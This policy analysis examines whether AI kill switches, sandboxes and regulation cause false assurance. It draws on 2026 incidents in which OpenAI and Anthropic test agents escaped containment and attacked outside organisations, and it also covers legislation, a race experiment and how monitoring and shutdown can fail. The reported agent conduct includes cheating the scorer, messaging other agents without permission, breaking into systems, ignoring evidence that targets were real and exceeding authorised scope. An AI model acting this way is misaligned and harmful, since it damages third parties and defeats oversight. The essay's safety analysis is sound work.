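The best-documented case comes from ExploitGym, a safety test OpenAI ran in July 2026 to measure how well several models could break into software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, a group of isolated virtual computers meant to keep the models away from the public internet and OpenAI's own systems.

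Inside the sandbox, OpenAI tested its models without most of the protections it puts around the models it sells. It switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, because they would have hidden what the models could do. It also left out the standing instructions that tell a model to stay within bounds, and the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company already monitored its models' written reasoning in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests.

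The agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them.

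OpenAI blames both the models and itself. The models cheated, rarely gave up on impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. OpenAI had failed to extend its usual safeguards to internal tests, the sandbox had flaws nobody knew about, and staff didn't pass early warnings to the right people. The company concluded that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust".

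The need to test the models' full abilities is enough to explain why OpenAI left out the filters. It explains the missing monitors less well, because a monitor can watch a model without changing what the model can do, and OpenAI now requires monitoring in all such tests of its more capable models. Trust in the sandbox is a likely reason for leaving out the monitors, but another is the computing power they need, since OpenAI says it now uses much more for monitoring.

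OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during this test. If leaving out those protections made an attempt 100 times as likely, the sandbox had to stop 99% of attempts to bring the risk back to what it would have been with the protections and no sandbox. Leaving them out did let OpenAI learn more from the test.

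OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Nobody outside the company has confirmed these estimates. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in METR's investigation, notes that METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to learn that the sandbox was weaker than it thought.

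| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | Agents were scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, closed the known gaps and resumed testing on 7 July |
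| 19 July | Someone was using internal accounts in an unusual way | Began stopping the tests and, the next day, linked the activity to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. The most revealing decision was to resume testing on 7 July. Staff had just learned that agents could take over part of the research environment, but they repaired the barrier and restarted the tests without adding the monitors. They would probably have added another safeguard if they had thought the barrier might fail again.

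This looks like false assurance, but poor communication could also explain it. The people who restarted the tests may have done so more because they didn't know what another team had seen in May than because they trusted the sandbox. In that case, better internal reporting might have prevented the break-in even if everyone had trusted the sandbox just as much.

The evidence for moral hazard is weaker. Hugging Face bore part of the loss when the agents ran commands on 41 of its server processes and downloaded four private collections of code. But the agents also took over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI then stopped all work with the main model involved, and a two-week pause in some of its other training delayed its research. If OpenAI's staff believed the sandbox would hold, they can't have been knowingly risking another company's systems. Moral hazard could still have affected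 how hard they looked for flaws, since a company that expected to pay for all the damage would have had more reason to check.

### Tests that Anthropic wrongly thought were isolated

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the problem in six.

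In these tests, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and took passwords and several hundred rows of data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

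As at OpenAI, the models ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse, although they kept their safety training. Anthropic wrote that removing these protections "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." A month later, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the setup of the test environment.

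The Anthropic and Irregular case is stronger evidence of false assurance than OpenAI's, because the two companies relied on a barrier that didn't exist, while OpenAI's sandbox was a real barrier with hidden flaws. Checking every route to the internet before a test would have been much easier than finding an unknown flaw in a sandbox. Anthropic now asks its partners to make this check before every evaluation.

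The mistake also went unnoticed for months. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't begin its review until 23 July. According to a congressional letter published by Rep. Casar's office, nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

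Anthropic has also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. After further study, it concluded that the models had tended to ignore evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to do harm to finish their task. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

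The new explanation makes the missing protections more important. A reckless model needs something to stop it when the barrier fails, whereas correct instructions might have been enough for models that had merely been misled. Anthropic's tests suggest that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three original incidents. However, a monitor that reads written reasoning would have missed Mythos 5, because the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion.

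In April, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and had frozen changes to its main training environments for roughly a month. It admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. So the company was careful about the dangers it could see, but paid less attention to evaluations, where it thought a barrier had dealt with them.

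The placement of the barriers hints at moral hazard. The tests ran on separate machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data. That separation protected Anthropic, but the barrier that should have protected outsiders failed. This may be a coincidence, and OpenAI's case doesn't fit the pattern, because the agents there got into the company's own systems as well as other people's.

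### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI's decision to release its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was more deliberate. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed the model as its first to reach "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its safety policy. It began releasing the model on 3 September anyway, but restricted the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

This is how the policy is supposed to work. OpenAI presumably would not have released Astra so widely without the restrictions, so in that sense the safeguard led to a riskier model reaching the public. This is harmful risk compensation only if the restricted Astra is more dangerous than what people would otherwise have used. For example, if Astra's hacking abilities made it five times as dangerous as the previous model, restrictions that blocked 90% of the danger would leave it half as dangerous as the previous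 model, while restrictions that blocked 70% would leave it one and a half times as dangerous.

OpenAI had also added protection since July. It says it now monitors the reasoning of Astra-class models whenever they can use tools, including outside training and tests. If OpenAI were treating the feature restrictions as a reason to relax, it would probably have cut back on other protections rather than added to them.

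A few weeks later, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Restricting cyber features can stop a customer from using a model to attack someone, but it does much less to stop a model from exceeding its instructions during ordinary work. OpenAI therefore released one model when it had a safeguard suited to the main danger and held back another when it apparently lacked one.

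That counts against the strongest version of the critics' claim, that any safeguard is enough to persuade a developer to go ahead. But OpenAI made both decisions soon after an embarrassing breach, when Congress and the press were watching. It might have been less cautious otherwise. Shelving a release also doesn't remove the danger inside the company. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

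### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision is a different kind of evidence, because the company removed a safeguard instead of adding one. Anthropic had promised in its responsible scaling policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

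When Anthropic gave itself more freedom, it pointed to its rivals. If safeguards were the main reason for greater risk-taking, we would expect it to have pointed to better protection, so this supports the defenders' argument that competition makes developers take risks whether or not they have a kill switch.

A critic could reply that Anthropic replaced a firm promise with something weaker that still sounded reassuring. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, but these don't oblige the company to stop if it misses them. Having a roadmap to offer instead may well have made the promise easier to drop, though that doesn't mean the roadmap caused the change.

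Dropping the promise to pause could also give other companies a reason to speed up. The University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) describes a mathematical model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. In this model, the more firms there are, the larger the share each spends on speed. A firm may keep racing even when it expects advanced AI to do more harm than good, because it would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway. But if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its rivals slow down too.

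But a few months later, after the July incidents, Anthropic suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that it was the second leading laboratory to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI. The two companies were responding to similar incidents at around the same time, so neither had to fall as far behind as it would have by stopping alone. Both pauses were also partial and short. They show that these companies will sometimes give up speed for safety, which a developer indifferent to the consequences wouldn't do, but they are weak evidence of whether either would stop for a year while its rivals carried on.

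### What is missing from these cases

None of these episodes has a comparison group. To measure how much a sandbox affects behaviour, we would want to compare two similar companies, one with a sandbox it trusted and one without. The second company might keep all its monitors running, cancel the test, or run it with even less protection. Each possibility would give a different estimate of how much extra risk the sandbox encouraged.

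Comparing different parts of the same company provides a little evidence. OpenAI monitored most of its internal coding agents but not its sandboxed hacking tests, and Anthropic reviewed only a sample of transcripts from most evaluations. Both companies oversaw work less closely where a barrier was supposed to contain the danger. The barrier may not be the reason, though, because tests also differ from other work in how often they run and which team is in charge.

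Comparing each company before and after its incidents is also hard. Both added monitoring after learning that their barriers could fail, as we would expect if they had relied on those barriers too much. But the incidents also brought bad publicity and questions from Congress, and either could have made the companies more careful even if their opinion of sandboxes hadn't changed. OpenAI's new emergency-stop procedure, which Axios describes, arose from the same events.

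The cases also became known because something went wrong. Anthropic's first review found problems in about one run in 23,500, so nearly all of its tests passed without a known break-in. A low rate per run is still dangerous when a company runs hundreds of thousands of tests. But a list of failures doesn't show how often researchers trusted a barrier and learned something useful without harming anyone.

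The cases show that two leading developers relied heavily on a single barrier, ran dangerous tests with other protections missing, and were wrong about the barrier. This is good evidence of false assurance, but it doesn't show that total risk was higher than it would have been without the barrier, or that either company took risks because others would bear the consequences. A sandbox is also not a kill switch. The OpenAI staff who saw the alert on 27 June could have stopped the test, but nothing in the reports suggests they let it continue because they knew they could stop it later.

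### A race under controlled conditions

Experiments can provide the comparison that real cases lack. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online. Each played a company racing one rival to develop a technology.

In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more points straight away. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, and if they tied, each got 50.

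Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned. Its probability depended on how often the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% for the player's group.

The table shows the average points players would earn over the whole game under these rules if they made the same choice in every round.

| Player's choice | Rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
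|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, a player does best by being safe if the rival is safe. But if the rival is always unsafe, the player does better by always being unsafe than by always being safe, even at 90%. A player who expects the rival to take risks therefore has a reason to take them too.

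Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people facing a maximum risk of 90% would choose safe development more often than people facing 60%. They found no significant difference. They had also predicted that people who were more willing to gamble in a separate task would make more unsafe choices, but the data didn't support that either.

The clearest other pattern in the 2,888 choices that players made from the second round onwards was that they copied their rivals. When a rival had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that the player would do so rose by a factor of about 1.8 to 1.9. A player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development would then have a chance of about 65%.

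The effect of falling behind, which gives the study its title, was less certain. When both players had just been safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one version of the analysis, for example from a 50% chance to 43%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). In another version, which left out each player's first choice, the effect was slightly smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). When a player had just been unsafe and the rival safe, the estimate reversed, and a larger lead went with slightly more unsafe choices. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so confirming them would require repeating the experiment.

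The game's rules may also explain why people took more risks when they were behind. A player who was too far behind to win could not suffer a setback, so unsafe development carried no penalty and earned him more points. Real laboratories, by contrast, can still cause a disaster when they are losing a race.

A safeguard would make unsafe development less dangerous, so the three risk levels give a rough idea of how people might respond to one. Lowering the risk from 90% to 60% made little difference, which suggests that a modest safeguard might not tempt people to take more risks. People in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose unsafe development more often overall, although the difference was not significant from the second round onwards. People may change their behaviour only when a safeguard removes most of the danger.

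The experiment can't detect moral hazard, because each player's setback hurt only that player. Testing for it would require giving some pairs a stop button and others none, and having some of the setbacks hurt bystanders.

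## Whether lawmakers relax once a safeguard exists

Governments can also rely too heavily on a safeguard they haven't checked. For years, American regulators trusted the blowout preventer, a device on the seabed that should seal an oil well if other controls fail. On 20 April 2010, one failed to seal the Macondo well, which the rig Deepwater Horizon was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The blowout killed 11 people, and oil ran into the sea for 87 days.

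Critics of AI kill switches expect lawmakers to overrate the switches (false assurance) and to adopt them in place of broader rules (regulatory substitution). Either can happen without the other. For example, a legislature could overrate a weak switch and still pass a strict testing law later.

### The blowout preventer

A blowout preventer is a stack of valves several storeys high that sits on top of the well. Most of the valves close around the drill pipe. The last resort is the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut through the pipe and close off the hole.

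The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had reasons to doubt that the blades would work. In 2002 the consultancy West Engineering Services studied 14 newly built rigs for the Service. Half had not been tested to see whether the blades could cut their pipe, and only three had blades shown to work in deep-water conditions. The next year the Service began requiring companies to prove before drilling that their blades would work. But the official who approved BP's permit for Macondo later testified that he had never asked for the proof. The Associated Press reported after the disaster that the Service had also halved the required frequency of pressure tests in the late 1990s, after the industry asked for fewer tests.

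Preventers had a poor record in real emergencies too. In 2009 the risk consultancy Det Norske Veritas did a confidential study for Transocean, the company that owned Deepwater Horizon. The study covered 11 cases in which a deep-water crew had lost control of a well and activated the preventer. The preventer had worked in only six, according to The New York Times.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, explained in 2014 how the Macondo preventer had failed. An automatic system should have closed the blades when the rig lost contact with the well. It had two control units in case one failed. One unit was dead because bad wiring had drained a battery. The other also had a wiring fault, but a failed battery happened to cancel it out, and the Board concluded that the blades probably did close that night. By then, pressure in the well had bent part of the pipe out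 of the blades' reach, so they punctured the pipe without sealing the well. Routine tests had missed the wiring faults and didn't check whether the blades could cut a bent pipe.

*Deep Water* (2011), the report of President Obama's commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill, found that companies had moved into deeper and more dangerous water, but spending on safety, containment and spill response hadn't kept up. Nobody had equipment ready to cap a well at that depth. The Minerals Management Service had excused the Macondo well from a detailed environmental review. It had also spent years discussing a rule that would require companies to manage all their safety risks systematically, but the practice remained voluntary until after the disaster.

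This is strong evidence of false assurance, because the regulator had a study showing that the device might not work and still approved wells without asking for proof. The evidence for substitution is weaker, because the Commission also blamed industry resistance, a shortage of money and expertise, and the Service's conflicting job of collecting revenue from the companies it policed. Any of these could have blocked broader rules even if officials had distrusted the preventer. Showing substitution would require something like a memo in which an official rejected a stricter rule because they thought the preventer made it unnecessary.

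Later that year the government required an independent check that the blades could cut the pipe, and made safety management compulsory. It might have done both after any disaster that killed 11 people, so the new rules don't show how much the earlier confidence had kept it from regulating.

### California drops a kill switch, then asks for one

In 2024, California's legislature passed a kill switch requirement and broader rules in the same bill, SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed to be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the bill also required outside audits and clarified developers' legal liability.

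Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, writing in his veto letter that the bill "could give the public a false sense of security". He was objecting to the threshold rather than to kill switches, because he thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. He also complained that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large models, a passage that R Street Institute's *California’s AI Contradiction* quotes approvingly.

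Newsom set up a working group of experts rather than asking for a law that covered smaller models, which could have addressed his own warning. In 2025 he signed a weaker bill, SB 53, which also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). It doesn't require a kill switch or outside audits.

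SB 53 kept a size threshold like the one Newsom had criticised, but dropped much of what SB 1047 would have required above it. A politician can use a warning about false assurance to justify weaker regulation as easily as stronger regulation. But Newsom also had other reasons for vetoing SB 1047, which several of the largest AI developers had fiercely opposed.

Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, argue that the working group caused delay. They compare it to the studies that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for when they wanted to hold up legislation. The group's report came out in June 2025, more than halfway through the year's legislative session, and contained little about liability. Stein and Harris conclude that Newsom had, "intentionally or not", stalled serious liability law for at least two years. If they are right, a study delayed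 the broader rules in California, and a kill switch can't have done so because the state didn't have one.

Newsom changed course after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require a kill switch. In the same order, he asked for proposals to put outside safety evaluators inside AI companies, have independent experts verify the companies' safety plans, and make companies report more kinds of incident.

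The agencies answered in November with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The table compares its main proposals with the two earlier bills.

| Measure | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Report of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must be able to shut down their models | Yes | No | Yes, and they must demonstrate it |
| Officials can order an emergency shutdown | No | No | Yes |
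| Outside audits | Yes | No | Yes, by auditors the state licenses |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 48 hours |

The emergency power would let officials halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that the order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what went wrong and update its safety guidance. According to CalMatters, the power is for cases where a company refuses to contain the system itself.

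Under the report's proposals, developers would also have to show that they can shut their models down. The drilling regulator's rules required similar proof, but the regulator didn't ask for it, so the effect of such a requirement depends heavily on who checks. California would license the auditors and could revoke the licences of those who weren't independent or competent enough. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, which they want to keep as clients. The report suggests that the state might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own.

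In California, the agencies proposed the kill switch alongside broader rules. Random Lengths News reports that companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, against standards set by the state. Officials could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. The state had begun building its auditing system before it had any power to order a shutdown. Newsom had already signed two laws on AI auditing in September, one creating a framework for independent verifiers and the other a public register of auditors.

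In September, Oregon's governor also ordered new safeguards for the AI her state buys, including both independent safety reviews and consideration of a kill switch for some systems, according to MeriTalk.

The recommendations in the California package aren't binding, and legislators, who return on 7 December, could pass the emergency power and leave out the audits. Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom as governor, promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", but his statement, as CalMatters quotes it, doesn't mention audits or standards. One sentence is weak evidence of what he will leave out, but if California does substitute a kill switch for broader rules, it will probably do so by enacting only part of this package.

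### Two kill-switch bills in Congress

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules for developers. The House bill would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, or suspend accounts that the company or the Secretary of Homeland Security considered dangerous. The Secretary could also order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that violated these requirements or an order would face daily fines.

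The bill covers fewer systems than its name suggests. Broadband Breakfast reports that, besides the $100 million computing threshold, an operator offering the system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A company with a powerful new model and no customers would fall outside the bill, even if the model could break into other companies' computers. A legislator who thought the law covered every dangerous model would be making the mistake Newsom warned about.

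In the Senate, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it. "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch," he said, according to FOX 13 Seattle. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to move the bill forward by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul blocked it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and offered a committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because another study could add delay. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name eight days later, according to ITPro.

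Neither kill-switch bill had become law by late November. Lieu's was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and he wanted Congress to pass it before the newly elected members took office in January.

Broader bills were also stuck. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even manage to introduce a joint bill before the election. Congress hadn't passed a kill switch, so the talks can't have failed because members thought a kill switch had already solved the problem. The kill-switch bills, which were getting a lot of attention, might still have drawn effort away from the talks, although Everett and Gold's summary doesn't suggest this.

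In October Lieu said he saw a chance for targeted AI legislation before January but doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive package. He was still drafting his testing and auditing bill. Senator Maria Cantwell has also proposed safety standards, mandatory independent testing and outside audits.

Some supporters present the switch as a way to avoid slowing AI down. Nathaniel Moran, Lieu's Republican co-sponsor, said that "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should", according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. Representative Brett Guthrie, who also backs a kill switch, gave different reasons for ruling out a slowdown, saying that China wouldn't stop and that a worldwide pause would be hard to enforce. Both reasons would apply with or without a kill switch.

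Federal law could also displace broader state rules even if lawmakers didn't become complacent. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let states keep more protective laws, but the text hadn't appeared by the end of the month. The FRONTIER Act is a fairly broad oversight bill, so the danger for critics of kill switches would be a compromise in which Congress passed a narrow federal requirement and barred states from going further. California would then lose the power to require its audits, however worried its legislators were. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that prevents states from exceeding federal standards.

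### Governments that do less without a switch

President Trump has come closest to offering a kill switch as a reason not to worry. In an interview on the British channel GB News, Bev Turner asked him whether AI might one day turn against humanity. According to Axios, he said people would "always have something to stop them" and added, "We'll have a little gear. Boom." Standart's *Тръмп издаде голямата "малка" тайна за изкуствения интелект*, a Bulgarian news report, says the channel broadcast the interview on 3 September 2026. Trump also told Turner that AI had some negatives but that they would be fixed, and he praised data centres for creating wealth and jobs.

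Axios pointed out that no red button can shut off AI. The television host Jen Psaki accused Trump of telling the public that people could turn off a dangerous AI "like it's a toaster that you unplug", according to TheWrap's *Jen Psaki Argues Trump Doesn't Even Know What AI Is*. Senator Bernie Sanders replied in a post, reproduced in The Poke's *Donald Trump was asked how he’d stop AI destroying humanity* (2026), that there would be no "little gear" and called for an immediate pause in development.

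If Trump meant the remark seriously, it shows false assurance, but it is a poor example of a safeguard causing complacency. The device he described doesn't exist, so he didn't need a kill-switch law or product to feel reassured. He also gave the answer jokingly, in a long interview about many subjects.

Trump also gives other reasons for opposing regulation. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, according to Black Enterprise's *Trump Condemns Warnings From AI Experts As A 'Sick Conspiracy'* (2026). HotHardware's *Trump Roasts NVIDIA CEO On Stage, Says AI Doom Is A Hoax* reports that he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax at the All-In Summit, a technology conference. Someone who believes that can justify inaction whether or not a kill switch exists.

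His administration was also opposing AI rules seven months before the "little gear" remark and five months before Lieu introduced his bill. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

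The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models in June is a slightly better reason to suspect that safeguards take the place of new laws. It showed the administration that it could already force a company's models offline, which might make legislation seem less necessary. But Trump didn't mention the order in any of his September remarks, and he had opposed new rules before anyone used that power.

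The British government did less, for a different reason. Hale reported that in September 2026 the government rejected calls for a kill switch because a British power couldn't stop what people build abroad.

This reason applies to a power over foreign models, but it doesn't explain why Britain shouldn't be able to shut down a dangerous system running in a British data centre. It would also count against testing laws and compute caps that apply only in Britain. Britain's refusal shows that a government can turn down a kill switch without adopting anything broader. Together with Paul's objection in the Senate, it suggests that lawmakers may pass nothing if they can't have the narrow measure, though critics sometimes assume they would pass a better one.

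### What evidence would show substitution

None of these cases clearly shows lawmakers adopting an AI kill switch in place of broader rules. The blowout preventer case is the best warning, but it is mainly a warning about regulators who don't check that a safeguard works. California is so far evidence against the idea that a kill switch replaces other rules, because Newsom's agencies asked for the switch and the audits together.

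The European Union also adopted a stop-button requirement and broader rules together. Its AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one used in medical devices or hiring, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. It also requires risk management, record-keeping and technical documentation. This shows that lawmakers can want both, but not what they do after requiring only a stop button.

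Testing that would require a legislature that had passed only the kill switch. Congress may become one if it passes Lieu's bill before January, and researchers could then see what happens to the testing and auditing bills. They would have to account for Democrats winning majorities in both chambers in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That pressure could help broader bills advance even if the kill switch had made some members less interested in them.

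States might offer a fairer comparison. Some could require a kill switch alone, others a kill switch with audits, and others neither. If audit bills then failed more often in the states that required only a switch, the critics would have real evidence. But lawmakers in those states may already have had little interest in audits. Cohen and Einav's figures show a similar problem, because dangerous roads made seat belts appear to increase deaths.

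Records of private negotiations would help more than public speeches, which show how politicians defend a bill. A lobbyist who offered to accept a kill switch if legislators dropped the audits would probably do so in private. Drafts, emails and interviews with staff could show whether anyone made that deal. Researchers could also survey legislators on what they think a kill switch would do, and whether they would vote for a testing law if a kill switch law had already passed.

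The effect could also be real but too small to matter. Suppose a testing law would reduce the expected damage from AI by 40% and has a 50% chance of passing. That chance lowers expected damage from 100 to 80. Now suppose Congress passes a kill switch that reduces the damage by 10%, and the testing law, if passed, would still remove 40% of what was left. The switch would do more harm than good only if it cut the testing law's chance of passing to below about 28%. A switch that reduced damage by 25% would be worth having even if it ended any chance of passing the testing law, because the damage would then be 75. The objection that a switch would displace a broader law therefore holds only if the switch is weak, or the broader law is both strong and likely to pass. In the autumn of 2026, a broad law didn't look likely to pass Congress.

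## How shutdown mechanisms and circuit breakers fail

A kill switch can stop an AI system in an emergency only if people notice the danger, decide to act, reach every running copy, stop it and keep it stopped. If each of these five steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five work only 59% of the time. For all five to work 90% of the time, each would have to work about 98% of the time.

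A company that has practised cutting power to its own servers has tested only part of this chain. If it concludes from this that it can stop its AI in an emergency, it may be making the mistake critics call false assurance.

### Noticing the danger

AI companies increasingly use AI to monitor AI. Anthropic said in a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, that its automated monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour, according to Axios. The company designed 40 simulated attacks and tested the monitoring ten times on each. The monitoring missed 20 attacks every time, caught 8 every time and caught the other 12 only sometimes.

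The 50% therefore seems to be the share of attacks that the monitoring caught at least once in ten tries. On these figures, a single try would catch between 23% and 47% of them. A monitor has many chances to catch an agent that misbehaves for days, but only one if the agent does its damage in a single step. Anthropic made these attacks hard to spot, so the monitoring may do better against more obvious misbehaviour. But METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about.

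A monitor can also share the agent's mistake, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation.

Making a monitor more sensitive produces more false alarms. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its monitor catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless sessions. Staff receive about 109 alarms a day, about 100 of them false. After a few weeks, they may start to assume that any new alarm is false.

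### Deciding within half an hour

OpenAI requires staff to pause an agent's activity unless they find within 30 minutes that the monitor's alarm is false. This is a sensible default because staff who can't decide in time must still pause the agent. A rule that let agents continue until someone proved the danger would give staff a reason to wait.

Software can still do a lot in half an hour. An agent that takes one action every five seconds takes 360 in that time, and 700 such agents take 252,000. Whether a 30-minute delay matters depends on the kind of harm. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, so the delay would have left plenty of time. It would be too long if an agent were about to delete a hospital's records or send a large payment.

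A company also needs enough staff to carry out the rule. If each of the 109 alarms in the example took the full half hour to check, staff would spend more than 54 hours a day on them in total. The company could hire more staff, accept more unnecessary pauses or make the monitor less sensitive. The last option is the cheapest and most dangerous, and it would be hard for an outsider to detect.

OpenAI says it eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the delay. Such a procedure would be a circuit breaker, and every false alarm that triggered it would stop legitimate work. That may be acceptable for a research test that staff can restart the next morning, but less so for an agent that a customer relies on. An automatic stop therefore probably has to cover only a few kinds of behaviour, and staff would still have to judge the rest.

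### Reaching every copy

The number of people who must cooperate in a shutdown depends on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | What the stop could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Only on servers the developer controls or rents | The developer | Instructions already sent to other systems, and any stolen copy |
| On customers' own systems | Each customer, unless the developer kept a way to disable its copies | Customers who don't hear about the order or don't obey it |
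| Anywhere, because the developer has published its weights | Each person who has a copy | Every copy that the authorities don't know about |

Once a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The developer can withdraw its own copy and ask others to do the same, but it can't shut down the copies on their machines.

In the middle row, whether the developer can stop an agent depends largely on what runs on the customer's system. Many businesses run an agent's software themselves but send every request to a model on the developer's servers. The developer can cut those agents off from the model by refusing the requests, although a scheduled task or a program that an agent has already started may keep running. If the business has installed the model on its own system, the developer has no requests to refuse.

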